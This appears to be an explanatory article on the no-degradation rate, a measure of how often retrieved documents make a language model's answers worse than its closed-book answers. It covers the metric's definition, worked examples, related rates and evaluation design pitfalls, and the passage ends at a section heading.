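# The no-degradation rate: measuring when retrieved documents make a language model's answers worse

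## What retrieval-augmented generation is and how it can cost a right answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and adds them to a language model's input, and the model generates its answer from the question and the documents. Developers use RAG to supply information that the model's training data lacks or barely covers, such as recent events, rare subjects and private material like a company's internal files. The documents usually help, but for some questions the model answers correctly without them and incorrectly with them. The no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) named the measure.

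Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for a system with two trained parts. A retriever searches an index of Wikipedia, and a generator writes the answer. They saw the system as having two memories, the knowledge the generator's parameters hold from training and the index, which an engineer can replace when the world changes, without retraining anything. The generator worked from each passage separately, and the system then combined the results, giving more weight to passages the retriever had scored higher. Developers now commonly use a simpler setup, in which they paste all the passages into a single prompt for an off-the-shelf model.

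### One question, from search to answer

Take the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" and a system that searches Wikipedia. The answer is St. Louis.

Before anyone asks a question, engineers cut the document collection, called the corpus, into short passages that are searched separately. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million 100-word blocks and put the article's title at the start of each. Cao and colleagues cut at paragraph breaks instead. Either method can separate a sentence from the one that completes or corrects it.

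When the question comes in, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it. The long-established method is BM25, a formula that scores a passage higher the more of the question's words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the formula corrects for passage length. In the Olympics question, "1904" and "Olympics" carry most of the weight and "which" carries almost none. BM25 ignores word order and meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate this weakness with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that describes the actor Sala Baker as portraying "the villain Sauron" contains the answer but not the words "bad guy".

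An embedding retriever avoids this problem by comparing meanings, or something close to them. A neural network converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding (768 numbers in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues). Training adjusts the network so that a question's embedding lands near those of the passages that answer it, so a search for "bad guy" can find a passage that says "villain". The system computes the passage embeddings in advance. When a question arrives, it only has to embed the question and look up the nearest passages, which keeps a search over millions of them fast. Embeddings handle paraphrase better than BM25, which is strong on names and unusual terms.

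Whichever method ranks the passages, the system keeps the top k. Experimenters have set k, called the retrieval size, anywhere from one to a hundred. A larger k makes it more likely that the retrieved passages include the answer, but it also brings in more text that only resembles an answer.

A retriever normally returns all k passages the developer asks for, even when none of them contains the answer. The ranking score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it answers it. Karpukhin and colleagues collected passages that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer, and trained their own retriever to score such passages lower.

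In the last step, the model receives a prompt and generates its answer. Cao and colleagues' prompt begins by instructing the model to answer concisely and telling it that the user will provide documents that "might be useful for answering the question". The numbered documents come next, followed by the question.

The baseline for comparison is the closed-book answer, which the model gives from its own knowledge with no retrieved documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*. They withheld every other source to find out how much a model had stored during training. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the closed-book prompt is the RAG prompt without the documents and the sentence about them, so any systematic difference between the two answers comes from the documents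 and that sentence.

A model given retrieved documents still draws on its own knowledge. Lewis and colleagues found that their system could answer correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Problems arise when the documents and the model's own knowledge support different answers.

### How a near miss costs an answer

Asked closed-book, the model in this example answers "St. Louis". Now suppose that the retriever ranks first a passage from an article on the 1904 Games, and that the passage ends like this (the wording is invented, the history is real):

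> In 1901 the International Olympic Committee chose Chicago to host the 1904 Summer Olympics. Organizers there began raising money for a stadium.

The article's next sentence explains that the Games later moved to St. Louis, but the article was split into passages just before that sentence. The next passage is mostly about the St. Louis world's fair. It shares fewer words with the question and is not in the top k. With the Chicago passage in its prompt, the model answers "Chicago".

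Everything in that passage is true. It covers the right Games in the right year, contains the phrase "host city", and names a city. BM25 would score it highly, and an embedding retriever very likely would too. The passage is a near miss because the features that put it at the top of the ranking also make Chicago look like the answer. An irrelevant passage, such as one about beekeeping, would not have suggested a wrong city.

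*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of the same kind. The question was "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", which is about a character in an American soap opera. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, answered it correctly on its own. The search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett, and with that passage in the prompt the model got the answer wrong. "Jason" is the character's name in the question but the actor's name in the passage. Near misses like this are only one of several causes of lost answers.

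### Four outcomes, and what an average leaves out

Suppose an evaluator puts every question to the model twice, once closed-book and once with retrieval, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each question then has one of four outcomes. The model may be right both times or wrong both times. A lost answer is one it gets right closed-book but wrong with retrieval. A gained answer is the reverse, and is the reason for building the system. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) sorted questions into these four groups in *When Not to Trust Language Models* to check whether the passages behind the lost answers were worse than the rest.

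Most evaluations of RAG report something coarser, the average accuracy with and without retrieval. Say that a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book and 680 with retrieval. Accuracy has gone up from 60 to 68 percent, and a team looking at that figure would probably switch retrieval on. Two very different systems could have produced it. The numbers here are invented:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
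|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 600 | 480 |
| Lost (right closed-book, wrong with retrieval) | 0 | 120 |
| Gained (wrong closed-book, right with retrieval) | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong both ways | 320 | 200 |

In System A, retrieval corrects 80 wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. In System B, it corrects 200 but makes 120 right answers wrong, which is one in five of those the model got right without retrieval. The two systems have the same average accuracy because the change in accuracy depends only on gains minus losses, which is 80 in both. Average accuracy could even stay the same while the model loses 100 right answers and gains 100 others.

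Someone who cares only about the total number of right answers can be indifferent between A and B. But the gains and losses fall on different questions, and so often on different people. A user who relied on the assistant for a topic it handled well, and now gets wrong answers, doesn't benefit from improvements elsewhere. The wrong answers may also be harder to doubt because they come with a document that appears to support them.

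A second reason to count losses separately applies even if only total accuracy matters. System B's model can answer 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly, either with retrieval or closed-book, but the system gets only 680 right. If a developer could tell in advance which questions retrieval would spoil, and have the model answer those closed-book, accuracy would rise to 80 percent. System A would gain nothing from this, because it has no lost answers to recover. Cao and colleagues stress that a model can't get the full benefit of retrieval when retrieval improves some answers and worsens others.

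### From a requirement to a rate

Researchers knew before RAG had a name that irrelevant text could cause a question-answering system to make mistakes; Yoran and colleagues cite experiments from 2017. They added a standard for how a good system should behave, calling a model retrieval-robust if relevant context improves its performance and irrelevant context does not hurt it.

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, restated the conditions as two abilities. When the retrieved text contains the answer, the model should give that answer. When it doesn't, the model should disregard the text and answer as it would have closed-book. Some systems are instead designed to abstain (decline to answer) whenever the passages are unhelpful. Shen and colleagues object that such a system can never do better than its retriever and wastes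 what the model already knows. In the Olympics example, a model that abstains loses the correct answer, "St. Louis", just as one that answers "Chicago" does, because graders normally score a refusal as not correct.

Both versions depend on knowing whether the context is relevant. This is manageable in an experiment, because the experimenter picks the passages. Yoran and colleagues could give a model the top passage for an unrelated question. Shen and colleagues took helpful passages from the datasets, and for a distracting one they chose whichever of the top ten search results shared the fewest words with the correct answer. In an ordinary search, one of five passages may hold the answer, three may be near misses and one may be off the subject, so it's unclear what calling the whole set "relevant" would mean.

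In May 2025, Cao and colleagues at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan dropped the relevance test. They used whatever BM25 and an embedding retriever returned from Wikipedia, and checked only whether the answer to each question scored at least as well with retrieval as it did closed-book. The no-degradation rate is the share of cases that pass. They also defined one measure for whether adding more documents makes answers worse and another for whether document order changes the result.

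Cao and colleagues present this as a move from synthetic tests to realistic ones. That description fits much of the earlier work but is a little unfair to Yoran and colleagues, who had also tried the top result of a plain Google search, though they reported its effect mainly as a change in average score. Mallen and colleagues had already made the question-by-question comparison for one of their analyses. Cao and colleagues turned that comparison into a headline measure, computed in the same way for every model on ordinary search results.

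The new measure is stricter than the old definition because it counts harm from any set of passages, including a set that contains the right answer but still misleads the model. It is also looser, because it doesn't require relevant context to improve the answer. A model that ignored its documents and repeated its closed-book answers would have a perfect no-degradation rate, even though its retriever would add nothing. The rate should therefore be reported with a count of the questions the model gets right only with retrieval.

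Some later work reports gains and losses together. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a paper on RAG systems that handle images as well as text, reports a "correction rate" for gains and a "degradation rate" for losses. Its degradation rate is an average over only the questions where the model earned full or partial credit without retrieval, whereas one minus the no-degradation rate is a share of all questions. For System B above, the degradation rate is 120 out of 600, or 20 percent, and one minus the no-degradation rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12 percent.

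## Defining the no-degradation rate

Cao and colleagues express the no-degradation rate as an average over questions and retrieval settings:

NDR = (1/N) × Σ 1[ f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0) ]

Here q is a question, k is the retrieval size and o is the order of the documents in the prompt. The model's answer to q has score f(q, k, o) when the model reads k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) when it answers closed-book. The expression 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum Σ runs over all N combinations of question, retrieval size and order.

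The equation is written for a single retriever, but Cao and colleagues also averaged over their two retrievers. With six retrieval sizes and three document orders, each question produced 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 answers with retrieval. They compared all 36 with a single closed-book answer. If that answer was a lucky guess, it can count against the model 36 times.

The NDR is an average, so even a high rate doesn't guarantee that retrieval never harms an answer. Suppose two models both have an NDR of 75 percent. With the first, the answers to a quarter of the questions get worse in all 36 settings and the rest never do. With the second, the answer to every question gets worse in 9 of the 36. The share of questions whose answers never get worse in any setting is 75 percent for the first model and zero for the second. A better choice of settings might prevent the harm to the second model's answers but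 not to the first's. A team that has already settled on one retriever, one k and one order can avoid the issue by computing the rate for that setting alone.

Cao and colleagues note that the formula works for any task with a numerical score f, not only for answers marked right or wrong. They apply it to WixQA, a dataset with long answers, which they score by ROUGE-2 recall, the share of the reference answer's two-word sequences that also appear in the model's answer. With a graded score like this, a drop from 0.41 to 0.40 counts as a degradation just as a drop from 0.90 to zero does. Ties are also rarer, so harmless rewording can lower the NDR. An evaluator could count only drops above some margin, but would then have to justify the margin.

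The choice of score can also change which models look robust. Cao and colleagues rescored the answers to 50 WixQA questions by the share of the reference answer's facts that each one covered. For their three robustness measures (the NDR and two others described below), the correlations between the old and new model rankings were 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45.

### A worked example with 500 questions

With right-or-wrong scoring, f is either 1 or 0, and only lost answers fail the test. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 questions through one RAG setup and gets these counts (invented for illustration):

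| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 290 | 25 (lost) | 315 |
| Wrong closed-book | 60 (gained) | 125 | 185 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

All the basic rates come from this table:

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy (A₀) | 315 / 500 | 63% |
| Accuracy with retrieval (A₁) | 350 / 500 | 70% |
| No-degradation rate | 475 / 500 | 95% |
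| Degradation rate | 25 / 500 | 5% |
| Gain rate | 60 / 500 | 12% |
| Conditional loss rate | 25 / 315 | 7.9% |

The model gets 125 questions, a quarter of the test set, wrong both with and without retrieval. The NDR counts these as successes because retrieval did not make the answers worse.

Simple arithmetic shows why the change in accuracy depends only on gains and losses. Write b for the share of questions that are right both ways, d for the degradation rate and g for the gain rate. Closed-book accuracy is b + d, and accuracy with retrieval is b + g. Subtracting one from the other removes b:

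A₁ − A₀ = g − d

In the example, accuracy rises by 7 points, which is 12 percent minus 5 percent. Adding d to A₁ gives 75 percent, the accuracy of a system that always kept the better of its two answers. Cao and colleagues call this hypothetical system "perfect NDR".

### What the two accuracies reveal about losses

The two average accuracies don't determine the degradation rate, but they do limit it. Since d = (A₀ − A₁) + g and the gain rate can't be negative, the degradation rate is at least as large as any fall in accuracy. There is an upper limit too. Every lost question was right closed-book, so d can't exceed A₀, and every lost question is wrong with retrieval, so d can't exceed 1 − A₁. Together:

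max(0, A₀ − A₁) ≤ d ≤ min(A₀, 1 − A₁)

For accuracies of 63 and 70 percent, the degradation rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent, and the NDR anywhere from 70 to 100. In the worst case, retrieval would spoil 150 right answers and correct all 185 wrong ones. The range narrows as accuracy with retrieval approaches 100 percent. If a system is right 97 percent of the time with retrieval, retrieval can't have spoiled its answers to more than 3 percent of the questions.

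Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied the same problem for website changes and social programs. His "fraction negatively affected" is the share of people who would do well without a change and badly with it. He proved that limits of this kind are the tightest the data allow.

In Kallus's setting, nobody can count the losses directly, because each unemployed person either gets career counseling or doesn't. A language model can answer the same question with and without retrieved documents, so an evaluator who has both sets of answers should count the losses. Kallus's limits are useful to a reader who has only the published averages, or to a company running a live trial in which each user sees one version of the assistant.

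Kallus also shows that splitting the data into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 500 questions are about history and half are about sports. With retrieval, the number of right answers falls from 225 to 200 on history and rises from 90 to 150 on sports. This means between 25 and 50 lost answers on history and between 0 and 90 on sports, for a total of 25 to 140, or 5 to 28 percent of all questions. Without the split, the overall rise from 63 to 70 percent would be compatible with no losses at all.

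### Why a weak model can score well

A model that gets every question wrong, with and without documents, has an NDR of 100 percent because it has no right answers to lose. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem affects ordinary models too, in a milder form, because the degradation rate is closed-book accuracy multiplied by the conditional loss rate:

NDR = 1 − A₀ × (conditional loss rate)

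For example, a small model that answers 30 percent of questions correctly closed-book and loses a quarter of those answers when it retrieves would have a degradation rate of 7.5 percent and an NDR of 92.5 percent. A larger model that answers 70 percent correctly and loses a seventh of those answers would have a degradation rate of 10 percent and an NDR of 90 percent. The small model has the better NDR even though retrieval spoils a larger share of its correct answers. Its NDR could not fall below 70 percent even if it lost all of them.

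To keep a model from scoring well by being consistently wrong, Cao and colleagues use performance-weighted robustness, which weights a model's robustness by how well it does the task. The drawback is that a single score combines robustness and task performance, so it can hide differences in each. For example, suppose the score is the NDR multiplied by accuracy with retrieval. A model with an NDR of 90 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent gets 0.72, and so does a model with an NDR of 96 percent and an accuracy of 75 percent, even though the first loses ten right answers in every hundred questions and the second loses four.

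The conditional loss rate deals with the problem by leaving out the questions the model couldn't answer closed-book. It is 25 percent for the small model above and 14.3 percent for the larger one, which reverses the NDR's ranking. But like the NDR, it doesn't count gains. It is also unstable for a model that answers very few questions correctly closed-book. If there are only 15 such answers, each loss moves the rate by almost seven points.

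Conditional loss rates are also hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The 30 percent that the small model answers correctly closed-book may well be the easy ones, on famous subjects with plenty of good documents. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answer correctly closed-book.

Closed-book accuracy, the conditional loss rate and the gain rate are a good choice for an evaluator who has room for only three figures. From these, readers can calculate every percentage in the four-way table, and therefore the NDR.

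Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had studied a similar problem in image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. When a company replaces the software that labels a user's photos, the new version may be better on average and still mislabel photos that the old one got right. They called these errors negative flips. Their negative flip rate has the same formula as the degradation rate, with the old model in place of the closed-book answer and the new model in place of the answer with retrieval.

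To compare datasets of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues also divided the negative flip rate by A₀ × (1 − A₁), the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. In the 500-question example, this product is 0.63 × 0.30, or 18.9 percent, so the actual degradation rate of 5 percent is about 26 percent of it. This correction works less well for RAG, where large gains are the aim. Suppose retrieval corrected another 60 wrong answers and still lost only 25. Accuracy with retrieval would rise to 82 percent and the product would fall to 11.3 percent, so the relative rate would worsen to 44 percent even though the system had improved.

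### Retrieval size and document order

Cao and colleagues' two companion measures compare answers with retrieval to one another instead of to the closed-book answer. Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which an answer based on more documents scores at least as well as answers based on fewer. If a model answers a question correctly with 5 documents, wrongly with 10, and correctly with 25 and 50, the increase from 5 to 10 fails the test and the other two pass.

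The NDR for that question can be perfect or poor, depending on the closed-book answer. If the closed-book answer was wrong, all four answers with retrieval pass the NDR test, including the wrong one. If it was right, the answer with 10 documents fails. The companion measure counts the error at 10 documents in both cases, so it is useful for judging whether a larger k is safe.

This test is strict, since one bad answer in a generally improving series counts as a failure. Cao and colleagues therefore tried a less strict version based on Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the scores at every pair of retrieval sizes and counts how often the larger size scores higher or lower. They rescale the result so that 1 is supposed to mean the score never drops and 0.5 means no trend. Models scored higher on this version, and their ranking stayed the same.

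The formula as printed doesn't quite match that description. It assigns zero to a tie, so a question answered correctly at every retrieval size would score 0.5 instead of 1. Ties are very common with right-or-wrong scoring, so anyone reusing the measure should decide explicitly how to treat them.

Retrieval order robustness is based on how much a question's score varies when the same documents appear in different orders. The orders Cao and colleagues test include the retriever's ranking and its reverse, and a value of 1 means that order makes no difference. This measure and retrieval size robustness share the NDR's main weakness, which is that a question answered wrong every time counts as a success. Both also count a question as a success when the closed-book answer is right and every answer with retrieval is wrong, whereas the NDR counts 36 failures. Cao and colleagues sometimes combine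 the three measures in a geometric mean, which is convenient for a chart but makes it harder to see which kind of failure occurred.

### Similar rates with other baselines

Several other papers report rates that are easy to confuse with the NDR or the conditional loss rate, especially those in two October 2026 papers with almost the same name.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measure how often a false document changes a model's answer from right to wrong. They take a passage that supports the right answer and edit one statement so that it supports a chosen wrong answer. In their invented example, the edit changes the founding place of the "Aster Institute" from Northbridge to Southbridge. Their misleading rate is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book (without documents) for which the model, when shown the edited passage, gives the planted answer and not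 the right one.

The misleading rate has the same denominator as the conditional loss rate but includes fewer errors. If the model knew that the answer was Northbridge and now gives the planted answer, "Southbridge", it has been misled. If it replies "Eastbridge" or declines to answer, it has lost the right answer without adopting the planted one, so the misleading rate doesn't include it. The misleading rate therefore can't be higher than the conditional loss rate on the same set of edited passages. Neither rate, when measured on planted errors, estimates losses from an ordinary search, where most passages have not been tampered with.

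In a separate check, Zhou and colleagues also report a beneficial correction rate, the share of questions the model got wrong closed-book that it gets right with unedited evidence. They warn against subtracting one rate from the other to get a net effect, because the denominators differ. In the 500-question example, the model lost 7.9 percent of the 315 answers it had right and corrected 32.4 percent of the 185 it had wrong. Subtracting suggests a benefit of 24.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 7 points.

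The other paper, *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), defines the mislead rate as the share of questions answered correctly with clean documents that the model gets wrong once the documents are corrupted. The baseline is therefore a working RAG system rather than the closed-book answer, so the rate includes questions the model can't answer without documents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 42.3 percent of the paper's multiple-choice questions correctly closed-book and 98.6 percent with clean documents that stated the answer, so more than half of the questions it answered correctly with documents were ones it got wrong without them.

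Changing the baseline can turn a gain into a loss. When Yang and colleagues added to each document a false statement that contradicted the correct answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.2 percent on average. That is 10.5 points below its score with clean documents, the baseline they used, but 10.6 points above its closed-book score of 78.6 percent. A company worried about errors getting into its document collection needs the comparison with clean documents, while one deciding whether to use retrieval at all needs the closed-book comparison.

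*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) defines a parametric override rate with the same formula as the conditional loss rate. Both are the fraction of closed-book-correct questions that the model answers wrongly with retrieval. "Parametric" refers to the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. The two rates differ in the documents used. Yigit-Sert gives the model three passages per question and varies how many are deliberately false, from none to all three. The passages meant to be accurate come from a Wikipedia search that used both the question and its correct answer as search terms, which a real user could not do without already knowing the answer.

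GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly closed-book. With the supposedly accurate passages, its override rate was 37.8 percent, so it lost 28 of those 74 correct answers. This corresponds to an NDR of 72 percent over all 100 questions.

Other researchers have used negative flips to evaluate changes besides adding retrieval. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the rate to check whether a model stops giving some correct answers after it is taught to decline unanswerable questions. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies replacing one retriever with another, and counts a flip when BM25 found a relevant passage for a question and the new retriever doesn't. With one new retriever, only 24 of 143 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rest didn't, mostly because the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages.

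*RARE* (Zeng, Cao et al., 2025) sets a separate standard for questions the model can't answer on its own. If the closed-book answer is right, the model must stay right whatever it retrieves. If the closed-book answer is wrong, the model must give the right answer when the documents contain it and must respond that the answer isn't available when they don't. Under this rule, a model that is always wrong and never declines scores zero.

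Zeng and colleagues average the pass rate in four ways. Query robustness varies the question with typos, synonyms, changed grammar or irrelevant additions, while keeping the correct document fixed. Document robustness varies only the document, for example by deleting the sentence with the answer or by translating the text into another language and back. Overall robustness covers every combination of question and document versions. Real-world retrieval robustness is closest to the NDR because it uses the original question and the top three documents from each of several embedding retrievers.

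Their standard is stricter than the NDR's, as the 500-question example shows. Assume that the retrieved documents contained the answers to all 60 gained questions. The 290 questions that were right both ways pass, the 60 gained ones pass and the 25 lost ones fail, as they do under the NDR. The 125 that were wrong both ways pass only if the documents lacked the answer and the model's response said so. If that happened 40 times, the score would be 390 out of 500, or 78 percent, compared with an NDR of 95 percent. The stricter standard takes more work to apply, because the evaluator has to determine whether the retrieved documents contained the answer to each of those 125 questions.

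## Setting up the comparison with and without retrieval

Two teams can test the same model with the same retriever and get quite different no-degradation rates, because the rate also depends on which questions they ask, how they word the prompts and how they mark the answers. Cao and colleagues' benchmark illustrates these choices well, partly because they changed several of them after first publishing it.

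### The benchmark and its revision

The first version, from May 2025, had 1,500 questions from three public datasets. Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, and a full answer covers each reasonable reading. Cao and colleagues later replaced ASQA with three other datasets, bringing the total to 1,891 items. MS MARCO has Bing search queries, WixQA has customer-support questions about the website builder Wix, and SciFact-Open has scientific claims that the model must check against research abstracts.

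Both versions use BM25 and an embedding retriever, which in the current version is BGE, an openly available model. Each retriever supplies between 5 and 100 passages, and the model receives them in three orders. Two are the retriever's ranking and its reverse. For the third, the first version shuffled the passages randomly, and the current version uses the order from a reranker, a second, slower model that processes each passage together with the question and rescores the match. The change makes the test more realistic, because many working systems rerank their results and hardly any shuffle them.

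With 36 retrieval settings for each of 1,891 items, the full design requires each model to produce 68,076 answers with retrieval and another 1,891 closed-book. Researchers who compare models need that many settings to show that a result doesn't depend on one favorable setting. A team that has already built its RAG system needs only two answers per question, one from the system as it stands and one closed-book.

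### Choosing the questions

The revised benchmark covers more kinds of use than the first, but an average over five datasets is still a poor guide to any one product. For a support assistant, the best test set is a random sample of real customer questions, including ones that the help articles don't answer. An evaluator who writes questions from the articles will leave those out. The retriever can return only related articles that don't answer those questions, so omitting them makes retrieval look safer than it is.

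The reference answers and the documents should also date from the same time. Suppose the reference answer names the person who was mayor in 2019, and the retriever searches this year's Wikipedia. The model may name the 2019 mayor without retrieval and the current mayor with it. The evaluator would then record that retrieval made the answer worse, although it gave the user a better one.

Models may also have learned the answers to public questions in training. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on HotpotQA with no documents. GPT-5 answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31 percent. On QASC, a set of science questions, all three scored 75 percent or more. Liu and colleagues use the term "benchmark aging" for the rise in closed-book scores as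 developers train new models on text that includes a benchmark's questions.

When a model's closed-book accuracy is high, retrieval can spoil more right answers and correct fewer wrong ones. If retrieval spoiled one in ten of the answers that each model gets right closed-book, the NDR on HotpotQA would be 95 percent for GPT-5 and about 97 percent for Gemini. On a company's private files, where closed-book accuracy might be only 5 percent, it would be 99.5 percent. Results from a familiar public dataset can therefore overstate the losses, and understate the gains, that a company would see on its own files.

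Liu and colleagues address this by replacing the people, places and other entities in a question and its documents with unfamiliar ones, then discarding any altered question that a model can still answer without documents. GPT-5's closed-book accuracy on the HotpotQA questions fell to 1.4 percent. The method works well for comparing retrievers but not for measuring lost answers, because a model's degradation rate can't exceed its closed-book accuracy.

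The same is true of any test set whose developers have removed what models already know. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory systems of AI agents, tested three models closed-book on 1,604 questions and dropped the 190 that several of them got right, which would have been the most useful ones for a study of degradation.

### Keeping the prompts the same

The two prompts should differ only in the documents, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. In the first version of Cao and colleagues' benchmark, the closed-book prompt began "Answer the following question in a concise manner without explanation". The RAG prompt began "Based on your own knowledge and retrieved contexts" and told the model to ignore the passages if they lacked the answer. Only the RAG prompt included the rule "You must not refrain from answering the question".

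Under the earlier prompts, an unsure model could decline to answer closed-book but had to guess when it had documents. Some of those guesses would be right for reasons unrelated to the documents, and the evaluator would still count them as gains from retrieval. The current prompts avoid this because the RAG version adds only the documents and one sentence about them.

A larger distortion arises when only the RAG prompt tells the model to answer from the documents alone. Developers use this instruction to stop a system from making things up. It seems to make no sense without documents, so an evaluator who creates the baseline by deleting the documents will delete the instruction too. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) points out that each prompt is reasonable on its own, but the comparison then changes both the documents and the instruction. If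 the passages lack an answer that the model can produce without them, the model may give that answer closed-book but is instructed not to with retrieval. The evaluator then attributes the loss to the documents, although the instruction caused it.

Differences between prompts may explain some of the harm in published comparisons. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports that a small Llama model scored 83.7 percent closed-book and 77.6 percent with untampered passages. However, only the prompt with passages restricted the model to the context, and Fasolino cautions that the two conditions are not strictly matched.

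Putting the strict instruction in both prompts doesn't solve the problem. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* includes a test of six models on questions about a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the reference answer:

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Prompt that allows own knowledge |
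|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Wrong | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not tested |

Under the strict prompt with no facts, the models scored only 0.035. They scored 0.231 when they had wrong facts and permission to use their own knowledge. Wrong facts can't supply right answers, so the models evidently knew more than the lower score suggests. A strict closed-book prompt mostly measures whether a model obeys the instruction. Using it as the baseline would make retrieval look harmless, because the models would have hardly any right answers to lose.

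A better design has three conditions: closed-book, retrieval with permission to use the model's own knowledge, and retrieval with the strict prompt. The change from the first to the second is the effect of the documents, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of the instruction. A team that can run only two conditions and plans to ship the strict prompt can still compare it with an ordinary closed-book prompt, but should describe the result as the effect of the whole system. *MisleadQA* (2026) gives a reason not to try to explain the result further: an instruction to stay faithful to the context simultaneously changes how much the model uses the context, how much it relies on its own knowledge and how often it declines to answer.

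Other settings should match too. For its closed-book test, *RECON* kept the main evaluation's temperature (the setting for randomness), number of retries and output format, and changed only the part of the answering prompt that describes the context.

Reasoning is the setting most likely to matter. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied closed-book questions that models get wrong even though they seem to know the answer. Giving a model the first token (a word or part of a word) of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers, depending on the model. The models could also solve most of those questions without the hint if they reasoned step by step and had several attempts. An evaluator who allows reasoning only with retrieval will credit the documents with answers that the model could have worked out alone. If the evaluator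 instead switches reasoning off only for long RAG prompts to save money, the documents will be blamed for errors caused by the lack of reasoning.

The same length limit can affect the two conditions differently, because a model with documents may quote from them and reach the limit before it answers. In the first version of their benchmark, Cao and colleagues set a limit of 100 tokens and confirmed that no answer exceeded it. This check is easy, and it is important for models that reason at length.

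### Marking answers right or wrong

The simplest marking rule, exact match, requires the model's answer to be identical to a reference answer, usually after the evaluator converts both to lowercase and removes punctuation. If the reference is "St. Louis", exact match rejects "St. Louis, Missouri". Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference, so it accepts "St. Louis, Missouri" but also "either Chicago or St. Louis".

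Exact match and substring match are both sensitive to phrasing, and retrieved documents change how a model phrases its answers. Suppose a model answers "St. Louis" closed-book and "St. Louis, Missouri" after reading a passage that includes the state. Exact match records a lost answer, although both answers are right. Substring match can miss a real loss. If the model answers "St. Louis" closed-book but hedges between two cities after reading the Chicago passage, the second answer still counts as correct because it contains "St. Louis".

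Substring match can distort scores by a large amount. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a component trained to choose among candidate answers. The training and the first evaluation both used substring match, and the component learned to prefer long answers that listed several entities. Under a stricter rule, the system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of simpler systems changed by only a few points. Substring match had accepted 435 answers longer than six words from this system, compared with 32 from the plain model. Comparing the lengths of closed-book answers and answers with retrieval would quickly expose this kind of error.

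The same paper reports a formatting error that had the opposite effect. The prompt asked for possible answers separated by a vertical bar, and the scoring program kept only the first one. Llama 3.1 8B often used the bar to separate a drug's name from its dose, so the program threw away the dose the question asked for. Scoring the whole answer raised the model's result from 14.0 to 27.5.

An LLM judge can see past such differences. Cao and colleagues' original judging prompt told the judge to accept an answer whose meaning matches a reference answer, provided that it adds no incorrect information. They now use three judges and take the majority verdict. Any two of the judges agreed on 91.8 percent of answers on average. The three judges' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.83. The formula is:

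κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cao and colleagues' figures imply a Pₑ of about 0.52, which is how often two judges would agree if each accepted 60 percent of answers at random.

A kappa of 0.83 is high, but many verdicts can still be doubtful. When three judges disagree on whether an answer is right or wrong, they split two to one, so only one of the three pairs agrees. An average pairwise agreement of 91.8 percent therefore means that the judges split on about 12 percent of answers, compared with the 5 percent that retrieval spoiled in the 500-question example.

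Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Marking short factual answers is an easier task, so the figure may not apply there, but a unanimous panel still isn't a substitute for a human check.

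### How a judging error creates or hides a lost answer

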